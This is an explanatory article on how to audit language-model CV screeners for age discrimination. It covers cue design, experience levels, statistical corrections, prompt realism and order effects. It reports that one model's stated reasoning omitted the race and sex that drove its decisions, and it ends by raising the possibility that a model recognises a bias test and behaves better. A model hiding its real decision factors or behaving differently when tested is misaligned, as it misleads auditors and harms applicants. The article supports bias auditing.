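The older applicant loses 10 points from the graduation year, wording and software combined. The graduation year lowers the score by 4 points with current wording and 7 with dated wording, an average of 5.5. The wording and software lower it by 3 points for the younger applicant and 6 for the older, an average of 4.5. An employer might defend some of the 4.5 points by arguing that the software suggests outdated skills. The 5.5 points are much harder to defend because they come from the year alone.

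The crossed versions are less believable for age than they were for sex. A model may mark down the CV of a 31-year-old who lists Lotus 1-2-3 because the combination is strange. Derous and Decoster saw something similar. The applicant with a young name and old-fashioned hobbies got the lowest of the four ratings, 3.21, compared with 3.32 for the applicant who seemed old on both counts. So it's worth reporting all four scores along with the two averages.

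Each extra cue doubles the number of versions, and ten cues would need 1,024 for every CV. Instead, the auditor can flip a coin for each cue on each CV and estimate all the effects together in a regression:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 C_1 + \beta_2 C_2 + \dots + \beta_k C_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $C_1$ is 1 if the first cue is older and 0 if it's younger, and $\beta_1$ is that cue's average effect on the score $Y$. This simple version leaves out interactions, so the auditor has to add a term for each pair of cues that might reinforce each other.

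### Does deleting the dates help?

Employers sometimes try to prevent age bias by removing birth dates, graduation years and employment dates before anyone scores the CV. The CV of a 61-year-old called Lisa could still hint at her age through her first name, her AOL address, a degree from Trenton State College and a line about Lotus 1-2-3. If the software replaces each pair of employment dates with a duration, the model can add up the durations. Jobs of 6, 9, 12 and 8 years make 35 years of work, so she's at least 51 if she started at 16 or later.

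Derous and Decoster tested part of this remedy on their human recruiters by showing birth dates to only some of them. None of the CVs gave years of experience. Hiding the birth date didn't significantly change the penalty for an old-sounding name or old-fashioned hobbies, but it slightly lowered ratings overall.

The evidence on language models concerns race and sex rather than age. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models identified ethnicity and sex from CVs without names, using only details such as languages and hobbies. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages listed, and removing those cut the score to 0.130. They inferred sex mostly from hobbies and other activities. If age works the same way, deleting one or two cues could help a lot, but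 only if the model relies on those cues.

Some clues are too subtle for a person to spot. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) studied German CVs written by language models, which the researchers had anonymised and reworded to be gender-neutral. A statistical classifier could still predict the applicant's sex, mainly from a small set of words. One was *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, which appeared more often in the women's CVs but which an editor deleting gendered words would have no reason to remove.

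None of these three studies tested whether a model can still infer age once the dates are gone. An auditor could test this with little effort by taking real CVs from people whose ages are known, deleting the dates, and asking the model for each person's age. The auditor would then compare the model's average error with the error from guessing the group's average age every time. If the model does much better, the remaining text still reveals age. Removing the other cues and putting them back one at a time would then show which of them reveal it.

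If an employer removes the dates from every CV, their absence gives no information about a particular applicant. But *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters* (Sandle, 2026) reports survey data suggesting that candidates now use AI to edit signs of age and seniority out of their own CVs. If mostly older people do this, missing dates become an age cue.

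## How much experience should the older applicant be given?

After choosing the age cues, an auditor still has to write a work history for each applicant. Suppose two applicants for a bookkeeping job in 2026 both finished college at 22. The 31-year-old graduated in 2017 and has worked as a bookkeeper for nine years. The 58-year-old graduated in 1990, so she could have 36 years of experience.

In the equal-experience design, the auditor gives the older applicant the same nine years of relevant work as the younger one. In the age-typical experience design, the auditor gives her the longer history that a 58-year-old would usually have. This choice can determine whether the audit finds any bias.

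### What each design asks

The equal-experience design tests whether a screener treats an older applicant worse than a younger one who has done the same amount of relevant work. It's the closest equivalent to swapping a name. But it leaves 27 years between the older applicant's degree and her first bookkeeping job. Leaving them blank creates a suspicious gap, and filling them with warehouse work makes her someone who changed career at 49. Removing the graduation year hides the gap but also removes the best age cue.

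Neumark (2012) warned in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that employers are likely to assume something bad about an older applicant with a short work history, even when the CVs share many other qualifications. A study could then report age discrimination when employers were partly reacting to the unusually short work history.

The age-typical design compares an ordinary older applicant with an ordinary younger one. Both CVs look normal, but the applicants differ in experience as well as age. The extra experience might raise the older applicant's score and hide a penalty for age. Or it might make her look overqualified, which, as Neumark explains, can put employers off because they expect her to get better offers elsewhere.

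### Both kinds of CV in one experiment

In their large American experiment, Neumark, Burn and Button gave some older applicants as little experience as the younger applicants, and others an amount in keeping with their age. They wanted to know whether the equal-experience CVs exaggerated age discrimination.

The choice between equal and age-typical experience mattered for janitor jobs, so Neumark, Burn and Button (2016), in *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, dropped the equal-experience CVs when they analysed older men applying for those jobs. With only age-typical CVs left, employers called back 29.6% of the men aged 64 to 66 and 32.1% of those aged 29 to 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers kept the equal-experience CVs for retail and security jobs, which suggests that the choice mattered less there. It also made little difference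 in Carlsson and Eriksson's Swedish experiment.

Human employers sometimes react to the design and sometimes don't, so an auditor has to test whether a language model does.

### A screener that marks down long careers

Suppose a screener gives any suitable bookkeeper 80 points, subtracts 20 if the CV shows more than 15 years' experience, and advances everyone who scores at least 70. It ignores every other detail.

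| CV | Age | Years of experience | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 31 | 9 | 80 | Advanced |
| Older, equal experience | 58 | 9 | 80 | Advanced |
| Older, age-typical experience | 58 | 36 | 60 | Rejected |

An audit that gives both applicants in a pair equal experience would find no gap, even with a million pairs, while one that gives each applicant the experience typical of their age would find that the screener advances every younger applicant and rejects every older one.

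Suppose an AI screener rejects applicants with more than 15 years' experience. It doesn't use age, but the rule excludes most people who have worked steadily until 58 and almost no 31-year-olds. An employer might say the rule helps find people who will be content in a junior job. Whether or not that is true, an auditor who only compared applicants with equal experience wouldn't discover the rule.

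The age-typical design can fail just as badly. Suppose another screener subtracts 20 points for a graduation year before 2000 and adds 20 for more than 15 years' experience. The older applicant with 36 years' experience scores 80, the same as the younger one, so the age-typical audit finds no bias. With nine years she scores 60, so only the equal-experience design reveals that the screener penalises age directly.

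### Direct and indirect effects

The three CVs in the table are enough to separate the two kinds of effect. Write $Y(a, e)$ for the score of an applicant aged $a$ with $e$ years of experience. Then

$$\underbrace{Y(58,36) - Y(31,9)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(58,9) - Y(31,9)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{Y(58,36) - Y(58,9)}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The direct effect is the effect of age when experience stays the same. The indirect effect is the effect of age through the longer work history that comes with it. The screener that marks down long careers has a direct effect of 0 and an indirect effect of −20, for a total of −20. The one that penalises old graduation years has a direct effect of −20 and an indirect effect of +20, for a total of 0.

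Comparing applicants with equal experience measures the direct effect of age, and comparing applicants with experience typical of their ages measures the total effect. An auditor who runs both comparisons can subtract the direct effect from the total to get the indirect effect, which comes through experience.

Keita and colleagues could build all four combinations of header and description in their study of sex and wording. In the age audit, the fourth CV would belong to a 31-year-old with 36 years' experience, which is impossible. The auditor therefore can't check whether the direct effect of age is the same among very experienced applicants. The best available check compares applicants who are closer in age, such as a 45-year-old and a 58-year-old who both have 20 years' experience.

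An auditor also doesn't need to choose a single level of experience when a model screens the applicants, because extra CVs are easy to test. The auditor can keep the age at 58 and try 5, 9, 15, 16, 25 and 36 years of experience. With the screener in the table, the score would drop by 20 points between 15 and 16 years, which would reveal the rule.

### PopResume

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to make this kind of split for sex and race using a more realistic set of applicants. Most audits attach names to CVs at random, so they can't measure how a screener responds to the actual differences in qualifications between men and women in the workforce.

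The researchers generated 60,884 CVs in five occupations. They drew each person's sex, race, age, state and education from the 2023 American Community Survey, a large government survey. They estimated years of experience from a survey that follows households over time, and took names from birth and census records. Four language models and four models that can also read images scored the CVs from 0 to 100 for a job.

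They then split the indirect effect in two. One part goes through education and experience, which an employer may be able to justify using. The other goes through name and state, which can stand in for sex or race. They call this second part redlining, after the practice of refusing loans to people in particular neighbourhoods.

They looked at 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and trait:

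- In 6, the direct and indirect effects pointed in opposite directions and roughly cancelled, as they do for the screener that penalises old graduation years. An audit that compared only average scores would have cleared these models.
- In another 6, the gap went only through qualifications.
- In 6 more, it went only through name and state.
- In 53, both qualifications and name or state played a part.

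In 80 of the 120 combinations, the CVs had no photo and didn't state the applicant's sex or race. The researchers still found a direct effect in 49 of those 80, and conclude that the models guessed the trait and used it. That may be right, but a model that reads only a CV can respond to someone's sex only through something on the page. A "direct" effect here must therefore come through a detail that the analysis left out or measured too coarsely. The researchers merged categories in variables that had a great many of them, which could produce such an effect.

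PopResume doesn't test for age bias. Its applicants are all between 18 and 44, and the analysis holds age constant as a background variable. Extending it to 58-year-olds would take more than adding older people to the sample, because the method has to estimate how an older applicant with a younger person's experience would score, and few 58-year-olds in realistic data have nine years' experience. An auditor who writes the CVs can create such an applicant, but she would be unusual.

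Yu and colleagues also haven't tested whether their method gives the right answer when the bias is known. They suggest building models with bias planted in a particular route and checking whether the method detects it. An age auditor can do a simpler version of this by running the whole analysis on a made-up screener, such as the one with the 15-year rule, before running it on the real one.

### The Heckman and Siegelman critique

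Even if the auditor gets the experience exactly right, a comparison of callbacks could still mislead, as James Heckman, an economist, and Peter Siegelman, a legal scholar, argued in 1993. They were writing about audits with live testers, but the argument also applies to correspondence studies. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concludes that such audits can find discrimination where there is none and can also hide real discrimination.

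The critique starts from the fact that a CV leaves things out. An employer calls back an applicant if the quality shown on the CV, plus whatever the employer believes about the rest, clears some threshold. If the unseen part follows a bell curve, then

$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{quality} + \text{age effect} - \text{threshold}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\sigma$ is the spread of unseen quality within the applicant's age group. The age effect is zero for younger applicants, and negative for older ones if the employer discriminates against them.

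Now suppose an employer has no age preference, and the CVs' quality is one unit below the threshold. For younger applicants, with $\sigma = 1$, the callback rate is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. If older applicants vary more, with $\sigma = 1.25$, their callback rate is $\Phi(-0.8)$, or 21.2%. The study would report a preference for older applicants that the employer doesn't have.

This happens because an employer that sees a weak CV calls only if it thinks the applicant may have unusual hidden strengths, and a more varied group contains more such people. With a strong CV, the employer is mainly trying to avoid hidden weaknesses, which are also more common in a more varied group. If quality is one unit above the threshold, the callback rates are 84.1% for younger applicants and 78.8% for older ones, which looks like age discrimination. Heckman plotted an example in which one group's variance was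 2.25 times the other's. The ratio of the two hiring rates changed with applicants' quality even though the employer applied the same standard to both groups.

The two groups can also get equal callback rates from an employer who discriminates. If the age effect is −0.25, the older applicants' callback rate in the weak-CV example becomes $\Phi(-1.25/1.25)$, or 15.9%, the same as the younger applicants' rate.

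Older applicants may vary more than younger ones. Neumark and colleagues point out that earnings spread out with age, because differences in what people have learned and invested in accumulate over a career. They say that the direction of the bias is unclear unless the researcher knows how the fictitious CVs compare with the ones employers usually receive. In the formula, though, a callback rate below 50% for the younger group means that the CVs fall short of the threshold, and callback rates in field experiments are nearly always below 50%. A wider spread among older applicants would then hide some of the discrimination against them.

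### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send CVs of varying quality. If a group's unseen qualities vary a lot, a qualification on the CV makes less difference to whether its members clear the threshold. Comparing how much the same qualification helps each group therefore gives the ratio of the spreads of their unseen qualities.

Say a bookkeeping certificate adds half a unit of quality. The formula gives these callback rates:

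| Applicant | Without certificate | With certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, $\sigma = 1$ | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Older, $\sigma = 1.25$, age effect −0.25 | 15.9% | 27.4% |

A researcher who sent only the CVs without certificates would find no gap. Using both columns, the researcher can convert each rate back into a position on the bell curve. The certificate moves the younger applicant up by 0.5, from −1 to −0.5, and the older one up by 0.4, from −1 to −0.6. Dividing 0.5 by 0.4 gives 1.25, the ratio of the spreads. Multiplying the older applicant's positions by 1.25 gives −1.25 and −0.75. Each is 0.25 below the younger applicant's position, and this difference is the hidden age penalty.

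Researchers estimate all of this at once with a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes that lets the spread differ between groups. Neumark was able to try it on Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because they had sent both stronger and weaker CVs, though for a different purpose.

The method needs a qualification that affects callbacks, and it assumes that employers value that qualification equally in both groups. This can fail for age. A computer course might impress an employer more on a 58-year-old's CV than on a younger applicant's, because it counters a stereotype, or less, because the employer doubts that she'll use it for long. A researcher who varies several qualifications can check the assumption, because the ratio of the estimated effects in the two groups should be the same for each qualification.

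Neumark, Burn and Button built this into their age experiment by giving high-skill CVs five of seven possible extras, such as a degree, fluent Spanish, an "employee of the month" award or the absence of typing errors. The following estimates of the age effect, in percentage points, are based on about 7,000 applications from men. They adjust for details such as the city and the skills listed, so they differ a little from the raw gaps in callback rates.

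| Job | Before correction | Spread, older relative to younger | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | −4.4 | 0.84 | −0.5 |
| Security | −2.8 | 1.16 | −5.8 |
| Janitor | −3.2 | 1.33 | −8.4 |

The age gap in retail was the only statistically significant one before the correction, and it almost disappears afterward. The other two gaps grow, but only the one in security reaches even weak significance.

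Shops may still discriminate against older men, despite the retail figure. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so it is compatible with the original −4.4. None of the three spread ratios differed significantly from 1, so the data don't clearly show that a correction was needed. The method also depends on the extras, which predicted callbacks poorly in retail.

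### When the auditor sees everything the model sees

In a field experiment, the researcher can't observe what employers imagine about an applicant. Neumark notes that applying the critique to paper applications is odd, because employers who know only what is on the CV should all make the same decision about identical applications. He therefore has to assume that firms differ from one another or make random guesses.

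An auditor testing a language model can often record the entire input, including the prompt, the job description and the CV. The only remaining randomness is then in the model's output, and it may be small. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash score 172,800 combinations of an invented freelancer and an invented project, three times each. Scores differed between runs for only 2.48% of the combinations, and never by more than one point out of ten.

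Scores help even more, because Heckman and Siegelman's problem arises from a callback being a yes or a no. If the model gives each CV a number, the average difference within pairs measures the effect of age on that number, even if one group's scores vary more.

The problem returns when the employer applies a cut-off. Suppose a model gives older and younger applicants the same average score of 60, but the standard deviation is 10 for the older group and 8 for the younger. With a cut-off of 68, 21.2% of older applicants and 15.9% of younger ones pass, and with a cut-off of 52, 78.8% and 84.1% do. These percentages match those from the formula, and the auditor can now see where they come from.

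Real applicants would experience those differences, so it would be wrong to correct for them. But the auditor needs to know whether the test CVs resemble those of the people who apply, so it still makes sense to vary CV quality, as Neumark recommends, and to report the gap at each level.

Neumark's correction is harder to justify for a model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model gave signs of competence different weights for different demographic groups, although it showed little average discrimination. If the same is true of age, a certificate may help older applicants less because the model treats them differently, and an auditor using Neumark's method would mistake this for a difference in the spread of unobserved qualifications. With access to the scores, the auditor could instead report the certificate's unequal effect directly.

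Some of the original critique still applies if the auditor can't see all the information the tool uses. A vendor's tool may add information from a professional networking site, or compare applicants with an employer's past hires. The auditor is then in much the same position as an economist who sends employers fictitious résumés and sees only which ones get callbacks.

### Can anyone switch age and nothing else?

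The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a more basic objection, about race, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). Correspondence studies treat race as a trait that a researcher can change while leaving the others alone. She argues that race is a social category, made up of the ways a society ranks and treats people, and that it affects what the other traits mean. An employer can interpret the same school or job differently for a black applicant than for a white one, so two CVs that match line by line don't describe one person with only the race changed.

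The argument seems even stronger for age. Work history is a large part of what separates a 58-year-old from a 31-year-old, and the equal-experience design removes most of it. Nine years of bookkeeping is typical for a 31-year-old but leaves most of a 58-year-old's working life unexplained. Careful wording can't make those nine years mean the same thing on both CVs.

The best reply is that an audit only has to show that a screener responds differently to two documents when the auditor knows exactly which lines differ. It doesn't have to change anyone's age. If changing a date from 2017 to 1990 lowers an applicant's score by 20 points, that finding about the software holds however age is defined.

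If we accept this reply, the experiment can't establish by itself that the model discriminated by age. It can show that the model responded to these lines, but whether that is age discrimination depends on which lines count as age and which as qualifications. For example, if long experience is a qualification like any other, the 15-year rule is an odd preference, but if it's part of being 58, the rule excludes older people. Yu and colleagues accept the same point about their own split between qualifications and stand-ins for sex and race, and say that their categories are one choice among several.

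Kohler-Hausmann's objection loses force as the age difference gets smaller. A 40-year-old's career is almost the same as a 39-year-old's, so there is little else to hold equal. The Liepin study's before-and-after check relied on this. An auditor can apply the same idea to CVs by adding one year of age and one year of work at a time, from 31 to 58. Each step compares two ordinary people, but the steps add up to the total effect of age, including any effect of the added experience. To find the direct effect, the auditor still has to write the CV of a 58-year-old with nine years' experience.

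## How is the experiment run when a language model takes the employer's place?

Once the older and younger CVs are ready, the auditor still has to find jobs for them, submit them and count the replies, as in a field study. Employers in a field study may notice when several near-identical CVs arrive for one job, and every fake application wastes some of a recruiter's time. Using a language model avoids both problems. The model receives only what the auditor puts in the prompt, so the auditor can test fifty versions of one CV without the repetition being detected, and no recruiter has to read any of them.

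### The steps in order

1. Collect real job adverts of the kind the screener will handle. Gao and colleagues drew their roughly 6,000 entry-level postings from a commercial database, choosing firms to match an earlier field experiment at large American companies. Field researchers can use only open adverts that a stranger can answer with a CV. An auditor of a model can use any advert, including an employer's internal ones.

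2. Write or collect the base CVs. Real CVs are more realistic, but the auditor has to strip out personal details. Invented ones are easier to control, but they need checking. Castleman and colleagues had language models write theirs, then read a sample of 80 pairs by hand and removed four that contained minor errors.

3. Make the age versions from each base CV, using the cues and work histories discussed above. Bertrand and Mullainathan couldn't send one employer the same CV under two names, so they relied on random assignment instead. An auditor can give the model both versions for the same advert. A short program should then confirm that only the intended lines differ. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, used such a program to reject any reworded CV that had lost a required fact or gained a skill. It rejected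 5 of 510.

4. Fix the prompt and the exact model version. A field researcher never learns what instructions a recruiter was following, but an auditor may be able to copy the employer's actual prompt. Developers replace models often, so "GPT-4" is too vague. Most audits also set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are, to zero. Identical requests can still return different answers, so Keita and colleagues repeated some prompts to measure how much the replies varied.

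5. Choose the outcome, ideally the one the employer's software acts on. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, put 210 CVs to four models in six formats, including pass or fail, a numerical score and a ranking. Scores generally picked up differences in qualifications better than pass or fail did. A yes-or-no question can also leave nothing to measure. When the *Beyond the Name* researchers asked nine models whether to shortlist their well-qualified applicants, most of the models advanced everyone.

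6. Randomise whatever still varies, such as which name from the pool goes on which CV. It's also worth shuffling the order of the requests, so that a change in the model provider's service halfway through the run affects all ages equally. Each request should start a new conversation, or the model will see the earlier CVs.

7. Record every prompt and the full reply, with the date. Field researchers have to match voicemails to applicants, while here the problem is replies that don't answer the question. Gao and colleagues dropped any reply that contained neither "yes" nor "no". That is reasonable if failures are rare and equally common in both groups, but if a model refuses to assess older applicants more often, dropping the refusals hides a difference in treatment.

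8. Analyse the pairs, having decided beforehand which comparison is the main one. Running more versions costs so little that an auditor could try twenty prompts and report only the one with the smallest gap, or the largest.

The low cost per application also allows much bigger experiments. Keita and colleagues planned 1,490,400 requests, while Neumark, Burn and Button's very large field experiment sent a little over 40,000 applications.

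### Real applications from a Texas school district

Researchers had already swapped names in prompts to language models by 2023. In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues proposed using correspondence studies to carry out the bias audits that New York City and other governments had begun to require, and they demonstrated the method on eight models.

The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded video interview, which software transcribed. They then removed names, titles, pronouns and colleges, along with remarks that could contradict the new identity given to each applicant, such as a mention of a husband.

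To choose names for the eight versions of each application, the researchers trained a classifier on names from North Carolina's voter file and took the twenty full names it associated most strongly with each combination of race and sex. They also randomly assigned each fictitious applicant one of three similar Texas universities, so that the college couldn't explain a gap.

The prompt contained the job requirements, the CV and the interview transcript. The model had to summarise the applicant's qualifications, rate their experience, professionalism and fit, and then give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The main analysis used only the recommendation. The researchers asked for the rest because models often give better answers after working through a problem in writing.

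In a separate request, the researchers asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex. In most cases, more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. The exceptions came mainly from weaker models that refused or gave nonsensical replies.

The researchers regressed the rating on race and sex. Because the eight versions of each application aren't independent, they clustered the margins of error by original application. The models generally favoured women and minority applicants moderately, though the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models.

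They then repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5 with several changes:

- four rewordings of the prompt, which GPT-4 made by translating it into another language and back
- no request for a summary
- no interview transcript
- an added instruction to follow federal guidance on discrimination
- a mostly white school district in West Virginia in place of the diverse Texas one

The gaps changed a little in size, but the pattern persisted. That is reassuring about GPT-3.5, though the other seven models weren't checked this way.

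Gaebler and colleagues didn't test for age bias, and it would be difficult to do so with their interview transcripts and CVs. A teacher who has worked since 1990 is likely to mention that in an interview, so the auditor would have to rewrite the transcript as well as the CV.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues' June 2026 experiment is closer to the original field design. For each posting they built four pairs of applicants, with schools and past employers suited to the area and industry. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, sex and age. They showed the model each applicant separately, as a structured record.

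To test whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at discordant pairs. If $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white applicant advanced and $c$ the number in which only the black applicant did, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the statistic is $509^2/1396$, or about 186. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The four pairs for each posting aren't independent, so the researchers also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the 2.12-point gap. The field experiment they copied found a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters.

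The researchers used these models to trace how OpenAI's and Meta's results changed from one release to the next. A positive number means the model favoured white names.

| Model | Release | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |

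Nine of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured black names, and the other four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps are no longer significant after correcting for the fourteen models tested. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

The gap therefore reversed direction after 2023, but only one model represents the earlier period. Gaebler and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-3.5, which favoured minority applicants. The two teams used different versions, jobs, prompts and outcomes, and we can't tell which of these differences mattered, so a finding about "GPT-3.5" means little without these details.

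Both teams suspect that the newer models' preferences come from post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) present this as a hypothesis in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the Texas study.

Gao and colleagues didn't test age either, since the two applicants in each pair were the same age. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covered 29 models and found that they favoured women and black candidates but still penalised disabled ones, though less than human employers do. The disability result is a reason not to assume that newer models favour older applicants.

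An auditor could easily adapt the design to age by changing the graduation year in each record. The prompt would need more detail, though, because the original gave only the firm, job title, location and date of the advert. From that, a model would have little basis for deciding whether 36 years of bookkeeping was useful.

### A harmless edit and a real one

Any test of a model needs two comparisons besides the one for age. The first is a placebo, an edit that shouldn't change the result. Seshadri and colleagues used typing errors and same-group name swaps as placebos for a retrieval system. They didn't use them for written summaries, because they weren't confident the edits would be harmless there.

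Chen and Xiao tested whether restyling a CV changes how a model ranks candidates. They invented 102 candidates and presented each one's CV in five ways: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that a file converter might produce. Six small open models scored each CV separately, and the researchers then compared candidates' scores in pairs. Restyling the CVs changed the result in 29 to 46% of comparisons. Those figures include changes from a tie to a narrow lead, so they overstate how often a clear winner lost.

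An auditor who rewrites a whole CV to make it sound older will change many scores for reasons unrelated to age. A good placebo for changing the graduation year is a similar edit to the same line, such as swapping one college for another of equal standing.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year, and the model's decision differs within 120 of them. If swapping the college as a placebo also changes 110 decisions in 1,000, the model is unstable, and the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If the younger applicant wins 62 of the 120 pairs, there's little sign of age bias. If the younger applicant wins 100, and the placebo changes split about evenly, graduation year clearly affects the decisions.

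The second comparison uses a real difference in qualifications, which should change the result. Castleman and colleagues removed one, two or three of a job's required qualifications from some CVs, and added the same number of preferred qualifications to others. When two CVs differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 picked the better one 98 or 99% of the time, depending on which model had written the CVs. When they differed by one, GPT-5 picked the better one 83 to 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B did so only 44 to 50% of the time, mostly because it often chose neither CV.

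This control shows whether the screener can tell strong applicants from weak ones, and it also helps employers judge the size of the age gap. If an older graduation year lowers the score by 3 points and a missing qualification lowers it by 12, the age penalty is a quarter of the penalty for a missing qualification. An employer can grasp that more easily than "3 points out of 100".

### Showing the model two CVs at once

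Some screeners compare applicants directly, and the order of the CVs then affects which one they choose. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one with a male name and one with a female name. Each model saw each pair twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favoured it.

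If an auditor always listed the older applicant second, the auditor could expect the model to choose that applicant only 36.5% of the time, even if age had no effect. The older applicant's selection rate would be 0.57 times the younger applicant's. American regulators treat a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign, so the auditor would report serious age bias that doesn't exist.

Showing the model each pair in both orders separates a preference for an applicant from an effect of position. If the model picks the older applicant both times, it prefers her CV, and if it picks the first-listed applicant both times, it is responding to position. Labels should also be swapped between the applicants. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose A slightly more often, 52.3% of the time. Alternating the labels between the men's and women's CVs removed the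 apparent difference between the sexes.

Scoring each CV in a separate request avoids order effects, but it may also hide a tiny preference that a direct comparison would reveal by forcing the model to choose. The models Rozado tested picked the female name 56.9% of the time in direct comparisons. When they rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women scored only negligibly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference.

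Forcing a choice can also create a gap where there is none. *Beyond the Name* compared CVs that hinted at different ethnic backgrounds with versions that left out the section containing the hints. When the models had to choose, they mostly took the first CV, and they also tended to prefer CVs with the extra section, even when its text was neutral. This produced an apparent selection ratio of 0.39 between minority and Anglo applicants. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs a tie, and the gap disappeared.

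A CV with a typical older person's work history is longer than a younger person's, so a model that prefers fuller documents could appear to favour older applicants. An auditor should let the model rate two CVs as equal unless the employer's own system forbids ties. If it does, real applicants face the forced choice too, so the auditor should also force a choice and show the model each pair of CVs in both orders.

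### Prompts that are too simple

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used a short prompt, like those in many bias tests, to tell the models to act as screeners and not to discriminate. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, showed little or no racial or gender bias.

The researchers then added details to the prompt that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the instructions not to discriminate. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates for one Mistral model rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of black candidates. Three leading commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

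The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about wanting people from all backgrounds, which had seemed a likely cause.

Asking for reasons before the decision removed the commercial models' gap in the Meta setting, but the gap came back when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact*, a study of 18 models, found that asking for a rationale tended to increase bias, though the effect varied between models. An auditor therefore can't assume that either format is safer to test.

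The model's written reasons may not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet gave different decisions for 63 CVs depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. An age audit that searched the model's explanations for words like "older" or "retirement" could miss a large age gap in its decisions.

Ideally, the auditor uses the employer's real prompt, including the company description and any rule about how many applicants to advance. If that isn't available, the auditor can write several realistic prompts and report the results for all of them. The auditor also needs to check how strict the prompt is, because the results are uninformative if the model rejects nearly everyone or accepts everyone. Karvonen and Marks had to replace Claude 4 Sonnet with an older version in the top-10% test for this reason.

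With an open-weight model, whose internals anyone can inspect, an auditor can also alter the model's internal activity as it reads CVs, which a field researcher can't do with a recruiter. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of activity that corresponded to race and sex and neutralised them. In one test, the only hint of race was membership of a college alumni network, which could also signal prestige. Neutralising the patterns greatly reduced the racial gap, which suggests that race was the main cause. They didn't look for a similar pattern for age, but the same technique might help to separate a penalty for age from a penalty for an unusual work history.

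### Who wrote the CVs

Auditors often use a language model to write the test CVs, which can bias the result. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common. They had several models write a new opening summary for each CV based on the rest of it, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human-written one.

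Most of the models strongly preferred their own writing. After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers estimated this bias at 67 to 82 points in the major models. The bias is the chance of choosing the model's own text minus the chance of choosing the human's, so 80 points means the model chooses its own text nine times out of ten. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own CVs. The models compared only the summaries, and the effect could be smaller when they read the whole CV.

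If an auditor asks GPT-4o to turn a real 31-year-old's CV into a 58-year-old's and then has GPT-4o screen both, the model may prefer the older applicant's CV because it wrote that one. The same person or model should therefore write both CVs in a pair, and it shouldn't be the model under test. It is better still to use two writers, each for separate pairs, because the results can depend on the writer. Castleman and colleagues used Gemini and Claude, and in one comparison GPT-4o-mini chose the better-qualified applicant 90% of the time when Gemini wrote the CVs but only 74% when Claude did.

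If older people are less likely than younger people to use AI to write their CVs, screeners' self-preference will lower their scores. An audit that controls for self-preference by using the same writer for both CVs in a matched pair will miss this effect.

### Can the model tell that it's a test?

A recruiter who realised that an application was fake would probably throw it away. A model might instead recognise a bias test and behave more carefully than it would with real applicants. How often this happens in hiring audits is unclear.

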